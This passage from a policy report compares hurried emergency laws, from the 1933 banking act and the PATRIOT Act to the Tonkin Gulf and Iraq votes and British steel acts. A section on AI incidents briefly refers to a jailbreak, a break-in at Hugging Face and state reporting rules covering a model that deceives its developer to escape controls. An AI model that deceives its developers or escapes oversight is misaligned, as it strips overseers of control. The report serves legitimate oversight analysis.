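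The drafting was less rushed than the voting. In *Recollections of the Banking Crisis in 1933*, Awalt, who was then supervising national banks as acting Comptroller of the Currency, shows that two of the bill's five titles predated it and were not written by Roosevelt's Democrats. Some officials therefore knew parts of the bill well, but few of the people voting on it did.

### How the act reopened the banks

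Under the act, the Treasury decided which banks in the Federal Reserve System could reopen. If depositors at a reopened bank asked for more cash than it had, the bank could borrow against its assets from its regional Federal Reserve bank. The Federal Reserve bank could then obtain new banknotes from the government, up to the full face value of government bonds and 90 percent of the estimated value of commercial loans. The new notes did not need the 40 percent gold backing required for ordinary Federal Reserve notes, so a shortage of gold could no longer cause a shortage of cash. For weaker national banks, the government could appoint a conservator to protect the assets, and a federal lending agency could buy preferred stock to rebuild a bank's capital.

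The regional Federal Reserve banks could still refuse collateral they thought too risky. On March 11 Roosevelt promised them to ask Congress to cover their losses. In *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?*, Silber (2009) argues that this promise and the act together amounted to full insurance of deposits in the reopened banks, and that newspapers told their readers so.

Banks began to reopen on Monday, March 13, and people queued to put money back. The public had withdrawn $1.78 billion in the four weeks ending March 8, and returned about two-thirds of it by the end of the month. On March 15, the first day of stock trading after the closure, the Dow Jones Industrial Average rose 15.34 percent.

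The economists Peter Temin and Barrie Wigmore, whose work Silber disputes, give the act less credit. They attribute the recovery in share prices to Roosevelt's later inflationary policies and the falling dollar. They may be right about the months that followed, but a promise of inflation would have given people little reason to return cash to banks in March. Silber's deposit figures are therefore better evidence for the act than the jump in share prices. The success was also incomplete, because 4,215 banks holding nearly $4 billion in deposits were still closed in mid-April.

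Leaders in both chambers said the bill had to pass that night so that banks could open on Friday, but Roosevelt extended the closure and the first banks opened on Monday. Congress could perhaps have passed a short resolution to keep the banks shut and spent Friday and Saturday on the rest of the bill. But the Treasury needed those days to choose banks and send out new currency, and a visible delay might have frightened depositors. According to Greene's *Emergency Banking Act of 1933*, Treasury Secretary William Woodin thought the "extraordinary rapidity" of the vote itself encouraged the country.

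Congress soon fixed the flaw that members had complained about most. Long had warned that the bill neglected state banks outside the Federal Reserve System. By March 20, according to the Congressional Record, the House had passed a separate bill to let Federal Reserve banks lend to them directly, and it became law on March 24.

### Wartime powers in peacetime

Another part of the act drew much less attention. When Roosevelt closed the banks on March 6, he relied on section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which let the president regulate foreign exchange, gold exports and international transfers of credit. The country was not at war, and most of the transactions he stopped were domestic. Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, call his authority dubious. Herbert Hoover had considered the same step while president, and his attorney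 general had told him he had only a "shoe string" to base it on.

The Emergency Banking Act approved what Roosevelt had done and rewrote section 5(b) to match. The president could now use its powers in wartime "or during any other period of national emergency declared by the President". The new text also covered payments by banks inside the United States. It did not define an emergency or specify when one ended.

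Henry Steagall, who presented the bill to the House, explained this change in one sentence, and no member asked him about it. In the Senate, Arthur Robinson of Indiana came close to raising it when he objected to a neighboring section, which approved the president's orders under the 1917 act "heretofore or hereafter taken". He said Congress would practically be abdicating. David Reed of Pennsylvania replied that "hereafter" added nothing, because future orders would still have to comply with section 5(b), and Robinson dropped the point. Reed was right about the word, but the bill was about to make section 5(b) itself far broader.

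Later presidents used the section for purposes that had little to do with banks, and often cited an emergency that someone else had declared years before.

| President | Use of section 5(b) | Emergency cited |
|---|---|---|
| Truman, 1950 | Sanctions on North Korea and China | Korean War, 1950 |
| Eisenhower and Kennedy, 1960–1962 | Rules on hoarding and exporting gold | Bank crisis, 1933 |
| Johnson, 1968 | Limits on American companies' investment abroad | Korean War, 1950 |
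| Nixon, 1971 | A 10 percent surcharge on imports | Balance of payments, 1971 |
| Ford, 1976 | Export controls after the law behind them had expired | Balance of payments, 1971 |

Nixon's proclamation avoided naming the Trading with the Enemy Act because the surcharge fell mainly on allies. When an importer sued, the government cited the act as its authority, and an appeals court accepted that argument.

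In 1974 a special Senate committee led by Frank Church and Charles Mathias reported that the United States had technically been in a state of emergency since March 9, 1933. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, which ended most old emergencies and set procedures for new ones, but left section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act alone because sanctions and monetary policy depended on it. In 1977 Congress limited section 5(b) to wartime again and wrote a separate peacetime law with somewhat narrower powers, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The House subcommittee that handled the change worked on it for more than a year and compiled a legislative history of nearly 700 pages.

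Even so, presidents had declared 69 emergencies under IEEPA by January 2024, and 39 were still in effect. *The Secret Life of Statutes* (Coates, 2018) describes the attempt to restrain the executive as the start of the old act's reinvention.

Haste alone does not explain why the power lasted 44 years. Congress widened section 5(b) again in December 1941 and could have narrowed it after the war. But the drafters in 1933 had thought about time limits, since they let one new type of Federal Reserve loan last only a year unless the president extended it. A committee with a few days to compare the provisions might well have asked why section 5(b) had no time limit.

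### The bill that replaced the committee's bill

Members of Congress had more time after the September 11 attacks. Attorney General John Ashcroft sent them a draft of new surveillance and detention powers on September 19, 2001, and asked them to act within days. The House Judiciary Committee, whose members ranged from strong conservatives to strong liberals, negotiated its own version and approved it 36 to 0 on October 3.

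Senate leaders had negotiated a separate bill with the White House, which the Senate passed on October 11 by 96 votes to 1. Overnight, House leaders replaced the House committee's text with one much closer to the Senate's. The House passed the replacement on October 12 by 337 votes to 79, though many members had hardly seen it. The committee had wanted the main surveillance powers to expire after two years, but the replacement let them last up to five.

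Negotiators then settled the remaining differences without a formal conference committee, while anthrax contamination kept many congressional staff out of their offices. The final bill, the USA PATRIOT Act, appeared on October 23. The House passed it the next day by 357 votes to 66, and the Senate the day after by 98 to 1. President George W. Bush signed it on October 26, 45 days after the attacks. The bill is usually cited as 342 pages long, though it takes up about 130 in the denser print of the official statute book. Much of it consisted of instructions to insert or delete words in other laws, so a reader needed those laws at hand to follow it.

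### Section 215 and the telephone records

Since 1998 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had been able to ask a secret court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, for records from only four types of business: transport carriers, hotels, storage firms and vehicle rental companies. The FBI also had to give specific facts suggesting that the person concerned was a foreign power's agent. Section 215 removed both limits. The FBI could now seek "any tangible things" from anyone, so long as it wanted them for an investigation to protect against international terrorism or spying.

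Russ Feingold, the only senator to vote against the act, had read the section and offered an amendment on October 11 to narrow the power over business records. Daschle, the majority leader, asked senators to protect the agreement with the White House by rejecting Feingold's amendments, but did not argue that they were wrong. The Senate set aside the business records amendment by 89 votes to 8.

After the act passed, librarians noticed that "any tangible things" could include lists of what people borrowed. Partly in response, Congress revised section 215 in March 2006 to require senior FBI approval for requests about library records. The revision also required facts showing that the items sought were "relevant" to an authorized investigation.

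Two months later the secret court approved a program under which telephone companies gave the National Security Agency (NSA) daily records of nearly all their customers' calls. The records showed the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what people said. The government argued that the complete set of records was relevant because analysts could not find terrorists' unknown contacts without searching all of it. The public did not know about the program until June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked a court order directed at the telephone company Verizon.

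In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, found no case in which the NSA's bulk collection of phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. On May 7, 2015, a federal appeals court ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that section 215 of the Patriot Act had never authorized the program. The section covered records "relevant" to an investigation, and the judges thought the government's reading was so broad that it left the word with no meaning. The government argued that Congress had approved the program by renewing section 215 in 2010 and 2011, but the court refused to infer approval of a secret interpretation that many members had not known about.

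Section 215 expired on June 1, 2015. The USA FREEDOM Act restored it the next day but banned bulk collection. Telephone companies would keep the records, and the government would have to request those connected to a specific term, such as a telephone number. The NSA ended this smaller program in early 2019 after technical problems gave it records it had no right to receive. Section 215 lapsed again on March 15, 2020, when the two chambers failed to agree on another extension. The law again covered only the four types of business, though investigators could still use the broader power in cases that had begun earlier.

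More careful reading in 2001 might not have prevented bulk collection. The committee's report shows that the bill it approved unanimously contained a similar power over "tangible things", and the word the government relied on was added in the slower revision of 2006. James Sensenbrenner, who chaired the committee and helped write the act, later told the courts that Congress had never intended bulk collection. A reader in 2001 could have seen that section 215 had few limits, but nobody could have foreseen from the text how officials would later use it.

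### Who reads on members' behalf

Members of Congress say they seldom read long bills even when there is no emergency. John Conyers, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee in 2001, said in the film *Fahrenheit 9/11*, "We don't read most of the bills." In 2009 he asked what good it would do to read a thousand-page bill without two days and two lawyers to work out what it meant.

A member who reads that a bill strikes one phrase from a 1978 statute and inserts another learns almost nothing. Members rely on a committee that has studied the subject, on staff who write summaries, and on colleagues whose judgment they trust. Outside groups also read bills and complain to members about the parts that would hurt them. A legislature can pass good laws this way if somebody who did not write the bill has examined it and can warn members.

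That arrangement failed in 1933 because Luce, whom Republicans would normally have asked about a banking bill, had nothing to tell them. Members relied instead on their trust in Roosevelt, whose administration had asked for the powers. In 2001 the committee had voted unanimously for a different text, so members could not safely treat that vote as a recommendation of the final bill. They could still ask the committee's leaders about the final bill, which Sensenbrenner had helped to negotiate. Outsiders such as librarians and telephone customers lost more, because they had one day between the final bill's appearance and the House vote.

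Like the previous month's force authorization, the final PATRIOT Act came without a report explaining what the negotiators had agreed to, so courts had less guidance when interpreting it.

### Rules that give members time

Many reformers want a fixed interval between a bill's publication and the vote. The House's 72-hour rule is one example, but a majority can waive it, and suspension of the rules, which the House used for the final PATRIOT Act, bypasses it.

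In 2012 Senator Rand Paul proposed a waiting period of one day for every 20 pages of a bill. His rule would have delayed the 342-page PATRIOT Act by 18 days. But a bill's length is a poor guide to how much power it grants. The whole Emergency Banking Act filled less than three pages of the Congressional Record, so the rule would have delayed it by a day at most.

Hearing a bill read aloud is a poor substitute for reading it. In March 2021 Senator Ron Johnson made clerks read out a 628-page COVID-19 relief bill, which took almost 11 hours in a nearly empty chamber. House members did listen when a bill was read to them in 1933, but Representative Robert Luce told them that nobody could grasp it that way.

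Some states have put a waiting period for bills in their constitutions, so the legislature cannot simply vote it away. New York requires three days, but the governor can waive them with a "message of necessity". In January 2013 Governor Andrew Cuomo sent one for a gun control bill, which both chambers passed and he signed within about a day. New York's highest court had ruled in 2005 that it would not judge whether a governor's reasons were good enough. California's 72-hour rule, which dates from 2016, is stricter. A chamber can waive it only if the governor has declared an emergency and says the bill is needed to address it, and two-thirds of the members agree.

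Even California's rule would probably have made little difference in 1933 or 2001, because frightened legislators can usually get the two-thirds majority needed to waive it. In the House, 84 percent of the members who voted on the final PATRIOT Act supported it. A reading period mainly helps when legislators rush a bill without an emergency.

Thomas Gore, a Democratic senator from Oklahoma, suggested a different remedy during the debate of March 9, 1933. He accepted that the banking bill had to pass that night, but he wanted the whole act to expire at the end of the session so that Congress would have a reason to write something more mature. By the time the session ended in June, the House had a banking committee and printed copies of the law. Under Gore's plan, members would have had to decide whether to keep section 5(b) after reading it.

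## What happens when the executive supplies the facts?

A legislator can read an entire bill without knowing whether the events behind it took place. In August 1964 Congress authorized military action in Southeast Asia after two reported attacks on American ships, one of which never happened. In October 2002 it authorized war against Iraq, largely because of weapons Iraq did not have. Both times the executive held nearly all the evidence and kept most of it secret.

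### Two nights in the Gulf of Tonkin

On August 2, 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the destroyer USS Maddox in international waters in the Gulf of Tonkin. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008) notes that this attack undoubtedly happened. The Maddox was gathering intelligence on North Vietnam's coastal defenses, and South Vietnamese commandos were raiding the same coast under a covert U.S. program. President Lyndon Johnson did not retaliate, but he sent the Maddox back with a second destroyer, the Turner Joy.

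The most detailed account of what followed is *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* by the National Security Agency (NSA) historian Robert Hanyok, who used intercepted messages that earlier historians had not seen. On the evening of August 4, an American listening post warned that North Vietnamese boats were preparing for an operation, possibly against the destroyers. Radar contacts then appeared and vanished around the two ships. The Turner Joy fired more than 300 rounds, and the crews believed they had dodged over two dozen torpedoes. Pilots overhead saw no boats. The officers eventually realized that sonar operators had been hearing the ships' own propellers, whose noise reflected off the rudders during sharp turns.

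Within an hour of the shooting, Captain John Herrick, who commanded the patrol, reported that the action "leaves many doubts". He later suggested a "complete evaluation before any further action". But within three hours of the shooting, Johnson had approved air strikes on North Vietnamese bases.

Officials wanted proof, and that afternoon the NSA sent them a translated message in which North Vietnam seemed to report losing two ships in battle. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the military chiefs listed five reasons to believe in the attack, two of which came from this translation. Hanyok found that the NSA had probably joined two separate messages. In the listening post's own version, the North Vietnamese had lost two "comrades", not two ships, and the words probably referred to casualties on August 2. Analysts were unsure which day the message described and chose August 4 because of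 the time of the intercept, a decision Hanyok likens to a coin toss.

Hanyok concluded that no attack took place on August 4 and that North Vietnam's navy spent the night salvaging boats damaged two days earlier. The NSA had 59 relevant reports based on intercepts but used only six in its official chronology, all consistent with an attack. Hanyok found no evidence of a plot or of pressure from the administration. He thinks NSA staff believed in the attack and explained away whatever did not fit. In the NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), Louis Giles, the agency's policy director, called the case against a second attack convincing, though he disputed other parts of Hanyok's article.

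### What Congress heard on August 6

McNamara, Secretary of State Dean Rusk and General Earle Wheeler testified to two Senate committees at 9 a.m. on August 6. The three then went to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, where Rusk and McNamara repeated their statements, according to the U.S. State Department's *297. Editorial Note*. The Senate Historical Office's *Chairman J. William Fulbright and the 1964 Tonkin Gulf Resolution* (2023) recounts that the Senate hearing lasted little more than an hour and a half, and that the administration did not tell members about the doubts.

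A Pentagon officer had tipped off Senator Wayne Morse of Oregon about the raids. Morse asked whether North Vietnam might have seen covert operations as a provocation. McNamara said no, and Morse had no document to contradict him. Privately, McNamara had told Johnson there was "no question" that the raids had triggered the first attack, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 1964 Gulf of Tonkin Resolution*.

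The House debated the resolution for 40 minutes and passed it on August 7 by 416 votes to 0, as Voteview's *88th Congress > House > Vote 197* records. The Senate passed it the same day by 88 to 2, with only Morse and Ernest Gruening of Alaska opposed. Johnson signed it on August 10, six days after the reported second attack. Officials had drafted a similar resolution in June, which helped. Congress declared in the preamble, reprinted in Vassar College's *The Senate Debates the Tonkin Gulf Resolution, August 6–7, 1964*, that North Vietnam had "deliberately and repeatedly attacked" American ships.

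Members of Congress understood how much power they were granting in the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution. John Sherman Cooper, a Kentucky Republican, asked whether it would let the president use force that could lead to war, and William Fulbright, the Arkansas Democrat managing it, said he would interpret it that way. Fulbright also assured the Senate that President Johnson did not intend to widen the war. In 1965, Johnson began sustained bombing of North Vietnam and sent combat troops to the South under the resolution. By 1968, more than 530,000 American troops were there.

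Congress might have voted the same way if it had had accurate information. The first attack was real, polls showed 85 percent support for Johnson's response, and his administration had been looking for a way to expand the American role. But Johnson had not retaliated for the first attack, and he went to Congress only after the report of a second attack.

A similar incident in September suggests that waiting one more day in August might have changed the American response. On September 18 the crews of two other destroyers fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts and claimed to have sunk as many as five vessels. The military began planning another strike but also ordered a search for the next morning. The search found neither debris nor oil, and Johnson did not retaliate. The Maddox and Turner Joy had found no wreckage on August 5 either, but American planes bombed North Vietnam that day. By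 the time Congress held its hearings, a member who questioned whether the attack had happened would also have been suggesting that the president had bombed a country by mistake.

### Checking the story four years later

Fulbright came to regret his part, and in February 1968 his Senate Committee on Foreign Relations questioned McNamara again. In the transcript, *Gulf of Tonkin, the 1964 Incidents* (1968), Fulbright complained that the Pentagon had refused to hand over its study of how it had managed the incident. McNamara answered that the study's author had lacked access to some of the relevant information.

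The committee did receive intercepts, but they came from the NSA's chronology, so senators trying to check the official account were using the same selective evidence that supported it. According to Hanyok, the NSA drew on the chronology again for a Senate inquiry in 1975. His article appeared in a classified journal in early 2001, and the agency did not release it until 2005. The National Security Archive quotes a New York Times report that senior officials had feared "uncomfortable comparisons" with the intelligence on Iraq.

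In June 1970 the Senate voted 81 to 10 to repeal the Tonkin Gulf Resolution, and the repeal became law on January 12, 1971, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Congress Repeals the Tonkin Gulf Resolution*. By then the repeal made little practical difference. President Richard Nixon claimed other legal authority for the war, Congress kept paying for it, and American combat troops stayed for two more years.

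### Iraq, with three weeks to decide

President George W. Bush sent Congress a draft authorization for war against Iraq on September 19, 2002. The House passed a revised version on October 10 by 296 votes to 133, and the Senate passed it early the next morning by 77 to 23. Members had three weeks to consider the request, compared with three days in 1964.

When the request arrived, the intelligence agencies had no current National Intelligence Estimate, their formal joint judgment, on Iraq's weapons. Senators on the Intelligence Committee also insisted on getting one. Such estimates commonly take months, but the agencies finished this one in weeks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*. Congress received the classified version on the evening of October 1, the day before a closed hearing, as Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *Bush Speech Overstated Iraq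 Report; al-Qaida Link Wasn't Definite* reports.

The 92-page estimate included dissents, some in footnotes. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not think the evidence showed that Iraq had restarted a full nuclear weapons program. The Energy Department, whose experts knew most about enriching uranium, thought the aluminum tubes Iraq was buying were probably not for that purpose. Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq was building drones mainly to spread biological weapons.

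Few members saw these passages. They had to read the document in person, under guard and without staff. According to OODA Loop (2004), aides responsible for it said that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read past the five-page summary. In a later survey for The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*, 22 senators said they had read the whole estimate before voting, while the offices of 38 said they had not. Some of the 22 may have read copies the aides did not handle, and others may have misremembered, but even 22 is less than a quarter of the Senate.

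Other members relied on briefings or on a public version that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) released a week before the vote. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) found striking differences between the two texts. The classified version, for example, said that the agencies had "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical weapons stockpile, but the public one left this out. The public version mentioned that some specialists doubted the tubes were for nuclear weapons but did not name the Energy Department. A senator who knew the department's view from the classified text could not quote it in open debate.

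Reading the estimate carefully would have exposed the disagreements but not corrected the main errors. In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee published a report of more than 500 pages on the estimate. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) summarizes the committee's finding that the main judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting". Members would have needed that reporting, and people able to assess it, to discover the problem before they voted.

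### Why extra weeks did not correct the facts

| | Gulf of Tonkin, 1964 | Iraq, 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for Congress to consider the request | 3 days | 3 weeks |
| Main evidence | Reports from the ships and intercepted messages | Intelligence on weapons programs |
| Doubts inside the government | Herrick, and officials at the CIA and State Department | Written dissents by three agencies |
| What most members knew of the doubts | Nothing | What briefings and the public version told them |
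| First full official correction to reach the public | 2005 | 2004 |

The executive had real reasons to keep the evidence secret. In 1968 the NSA still feared that releasing the intercepts would reveal how well it could read North Vietnamese messages. But secrecy kept members of Congress from asking outside experts for a second opinion, and in 2002 they could not even bring their own staff.

Evidence from a single source can also appear to come from several. McNamara's five reasons seemed to support each other, although two came from one bad translation. Both chambers held hearings, but they heard from the same three witnesses.

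Doubt was also politically risky because both votes came shortly before an election. In 1964 politicians did not want to seem "soft on communism", according to DocsTeach, the National Archives' teaching site. In 2002 some feared that voters would think them unpatriotic, according to PolitiFact's *When a briefing isn't as good as a book*. Wrongly doubting an attack is riskier for a member than wrongly believing in one, because the doubter is likely to take the blame alone instead of sharing the mistake with most of Congress.

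Congress voted to authorize force against Iraq before there was an independent check on the executive's claims. United Nations weapons inspectors returned to the country in late November 2002, and by March they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. Congress had not made the authorization depend on what the inspectors found. Members had three weeks to debate, and they could have added that condition or waited for the inspectors' findings.

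### Who would hold the evidence about an AI incident

After an AI incident, the developer would usually have the model and the logs of what it did. One federal agency might have been told something. Members of Congress would probably have neither the evidence nor the staff to interpret it.

Unlike in 1964, Congress could hear from two parties with opposing motives. A developer has reason to make an incident look minor, while an agency that wants new powers has reason to make it look serious. The public dispute between the developer and the agency over the Fable 5 controls at least gave outsiders competing claims to compare. Congress would learn more by questioning the two separately than by hearing an agreed account. This check would disappear if both wanted the same thing, such as limits on a competitor.

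Laws that require developers to report incidents could help. California's SB 53 already requires these reports, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will require them when it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The table draws on the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
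|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | The same |
| Whether legislators see a report | If the office or the attorney general decides to send it | If the office decides to share it with other government bodies |
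| Regular report to the legislature | Yearly and anonymized, from January 2027 | Yearly and anonymized, from January 2028 |

California usually gives developers 15 days to report, which is too long to inform a quick vote. Congress passed the 2001 force authorization in three days. New York's deadline is 72 hours, about as long as Congress took to vote after the reported attack in 1964. The 24-hour rule is fast enough, but the report may go to a police force or another public safety agency that has no duty to tell a legislature.

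Both laws also define a reportable incident narrowly. It has to involve one of the following:

- death or injury after someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

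The June 2026 jailbreak apparently met none of these conditions. The July break-in at Hugging Face caused no known deaths or injuries, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the models had deceived the company in that way. A legislature relying on these laws might not have received a report of either incident.

Even a prompt report would give members only the developer's version. Both states ask for the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Neither requires the developer to attach logs. Developers may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, though both laws excuse statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The reports are exempt from public records laws, and because they go to state officials, Congress has no right to see them.

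SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers, and lets the attorney general pass their reports to the legislature. Such an employee could inform a legislator, as the Pentagon officer informed Morse, with less risk of losing a job. The law covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) found only two companies publicly known to be in that category as of January 2026, OpenAI and xAI.

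Government evaluators could provide a more independent check. By the time an incident occurs, the Commerce Department office that tests models before release may already know what the model can do. With continued access, its staff could repeat a reported jailbreak and try it on other models, perhaps within days. Unlike Anthropic's comparison in June, the results would not come from the company involved. But developers still take part voluntarily, and the office is part of the executive branch, as the NSA was in 1964.

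Congress could rely less on the executive's account of the facts by giving itself a legal right to see the evaluators' findings. A statute could require the evaluators to send a short written assessment, including any dissents, to party leaders and the relevant committees within two days of an emergency request. Members would also need technical staff with security clearances to help them read the assessment and question the evaluators who disagreed. This might not settle harder questions in time, such as whether copies of a model were running elsewhere, but members would at least know before voting which claims nobody had checked.

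## Does haste make emergency powers broad and lasting?

Hurried laws often give governments broad powers that outlast the crisis, but some laws that took years to write have done the same. Haste seems to do more harm to safeguards, such as requiring a judge's approval, which legislators tend to add later. How long a power lasts depends less on haste than on whether it expires unless the legislature renews it or continues until the legislature repeals it.

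### The ratchet argument

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs argued that the American government grew large through a series of national crises. In his model, government expands sharply during a war or depression and gives up some of its new powers afterwards, but never returns to its earlier path. He called this a ratchet effect.

*Wake Up to the Law of the Ratchet* (Hanke and Higgs, 2001) applied the argument to the response to September 11. In a crisis, governments pass laws, create agencies and enlarge budgets, and many of these changes become permanent, while beliefs change too. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs quotes the sociologist William Graham Sumner's warning that a government's experiment "enters into the life of the society" and nobody can get it out.

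Higgs's argument applies to crises whether or not legislators hurry. To blame haste, one would have to show that laws passed more slowly on similar subjects granted narrower or shorter-lived powers.

### Objections to the ratchet

In *Accommodating Emergencies*, the law professors Posner and Vermeule (2003) doubt that there is a ratchet, because governments have given up many emergency powers. They also question what would cause one, since voters and legislators who dislike a power can remove it once the danger has passed. Some scholars answer that people get used to having less freedom, but Posner and Vermeule reply that people can also get used to having more, and that court rulings protecting rights tend to last too. They add that a power may survive because it is useful. In a reply to a critic, Posner and Vermeule (2004) also argue that emergencies can make beneficial political changes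 possible.

Emergency powers probably last because they are hard to repeal, at least in the United States, where a president who asks for a power will sign the bill that grants it but can veto a later bill to end it. In Britain, a repeal bill rarely gets far without ministers' support. Both obstacles also apply to laws that legislators wrote slowly.

In *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7*, Vermeule (2008) accepts that executives usually gain power in an emergency, but denies that urgency and fear systematically give them too much. An executive that needs a bill quickly is also under pressure to make concessions. In 2001, the Bush administration asked for power to detain foreigners indefinitely on national security grounds without judicial review, but the PATRIOT Act allowed seven days and a right to judicial review. After the London bombings of July 2005, the British government wanted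 to raise the limit on holding terrorism suspects without charge from 14 days to 90, but the House of Commons allowed only 28.

Vermeule's evidence is weaker on how long powers last. He mostly compares what the executive requested with what it received, and executives may ask for extra to leave room for concessions. He acknowledges that Congress later made most of the PATRIOT Act's expiring provisions permanent. The Commons vote on 90-day detention came four months after the bombings, so it is better evidence that legislators resist when they have time.

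### A temporary act that lasted 26 years

On November 21, 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Eight days later, Britain enacted the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act. It banned the Irish Republican Army, let police hold suspects for up to seven days without charge, and let ministers issue exclusion orders to keep people suspected of terrorism out of Great Britain.

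The act would have lapsed after six months, but Parliament kept renewing it and passed new versions in 1976, 1984 and 1989. Many of its provisions then moved into the Terrorism Act 2000, which has no end date and took effect in February 2001.

Witnesses to the House of Lords Constitution Committee disagreed about whether the renewals were useful. Kenneth Baker, a former home secretary, said that Parliament always approved them but at least got to debate the terrorist threat. The law professor Brice Dickson thought they only looked effective. Debates were short, and members received little evidence about how the powers had worked. Independent reviewers reported on the act but did not address whether ordinary criminal law could have done the same job.

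Renewal did eventually remove one power. In 1998 a new government did not renew exclusion orders, which Parliament had created 24 years earlier.

Much of the act was less hurried than its quick passage suggests. Clive Walker, another law professor, told the committee that the Home Office had secretly drawn up contingency plans in 1973. He objected to the secrecy more than to the planning. But he blamed the rushed process for several faults, some of which made the act too narrow. For example, it covered only Irish terrorism and did not address electronic surveillance.

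### Two surveillance laws with end dates

In the summer of 2007, the Bush administration told Congress that it was losing intelligence because it needed court orders to intercept some foreign communications passing through the United States. Senators introduced the Protect America Act on August 1, just before the summer recess, and the president signed it on August 5. The act let the government collect communications without individual court orders if it reasonably believed the target was abroad, even when the other person was an American in the United States.

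The act had a six-month limit, which Congress extended by 15 days. The House then refused to accept the Senate's replacement, and the act lapsed in February 2008. The lapse had little immediate effect because surveillance that officials had already authorized could continue for up to a year.

In July 2008 Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act, which kept the central power but strengthened the court's role and required individual court orders to target Americans abroad. It also protected telephone companies from lawsuits over their help with the earlier warrantless program. The law ran until the end of 2012, and Congress renewed the power in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The six-month limit led to several months of bargaining, which produced better safeguards and a longer-lasting power.

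Britain passed the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act 2014 in response to a court ruling rather than an attack. On April 8, 2014, the European Union's highest court struck down the EU law behind Britain's rules on keeping telephone and internet records. Ministers introduced a bill on July 14, and it became law on July 17. The act let ministers order companies to store records of who had contacted whom and keep them for up to a year. Critics asked why Parliament had to pass the bill in four days when ministers had waited three months to introduce it.

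Two members of Parliament, David Davis and Tom Watson, challenged the act. In July 2015 the High Court ruled that the act's data retention section conflicted with EU law, but gave the government until March 2016 to replace it. An appeal then kept the section in force, so the government could use the power until the act expired. The European court ruled against the British rules on December 21, 2016, ten days before the act was due to expire, and the British appeal court confirmed the result in January 2018.

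By then Parliament had passed the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, after independent reviews, a published draft and months of committee work. This law, which took longer to pass, also let ministers order companies to keep records of which internet services people connected to. It required a judicial commissioner to approve each order, and it has no end date.

### What happened after the steel act

UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* (2025), passed on a single Saturday in April 2025, gives ministers broad powers over a narrow subject. They can give directions to any steel company whose plant in England is at risk of falling out of use, if they think continued use is in the public interest. They can tell the company to sign contracts, appoint officers or make payments. If the company disobeys, or might disobey, ministers can do anything with the plant that the company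 could do, and can enter by force. Disobeying without a reasonable excuse is a crime carrying up to two years in prison. Ministers may pay compensation but do not have to.

The act has no end date. Lord Hunt of Wirral, a Conservative, proposed that its powers should lapse after a year, according to Parallel Parliament's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Bill Debate* (2025). The minister in the Lords instead offered the reassurance that the government had deliberately limited the bill, and said "This is not about nationalisation", according to Parallel Parliament's *All 11 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 12th Apr 2025* (2025). He promised to return to Parliament if ministers needed more powers.

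The government needed more powers within about a year of the 2025 act. By February 2026 it had spent about £370 million on British Steel, according to UK Parliament's *British Steel* (2026). In May the business secretary, Peter Kyle, told a Commons committee that the act was "increasingly unsustainable" because its powers did not let him cut costs or improve performance (Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State* (2026) reproduces the passage). Talks on buying the company from its Chinese owner, Jingye, had failed.

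Parliament fast-tracked a second law, though this one took two months. The Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act received royal assent on July 15, 2026, and the government nationalized British Steel the next day, as The Irish Times' *Britain nationalises British Steel in bid to safeguard domestic steelmaking* (2026) reported. Jingye has demanded compensation for all its losses, most recently in August, according to Arnoldi's *Chinese steelmaker Jingye warns UK government may deter more international investment* (2026).

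The powers to transfer ownership expire after two years. In June the Commons voted 266 to 81 against an amendment to stop ministers extending them, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill* (2026). The Lords then secured a compromise that lets ministers extend the powers by only two years at a time. Both Houses must approve each extension, according to Eurometal's *UK nationalisation bill heads for final Commons consideration*. The Lords also added rules on valuing the company's liabilities.

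Kyle had promised to repeal the 2025 act. On August 10, UK Parliament's online text still showed it as in force, with changes pending.

### How slower laws compare

Each of the four hurried laws had a successor that Parliament or Congress took longer over.

| Hurried law | Its end date | Later law | Power added | Safeguard added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention of Terrorism Act 1974 | Six months, renewable | Terrorism Act 2000, no end date | Covers terrorism for any political, religious or ideological cause | A judge must approve detention beyond 48 hours |
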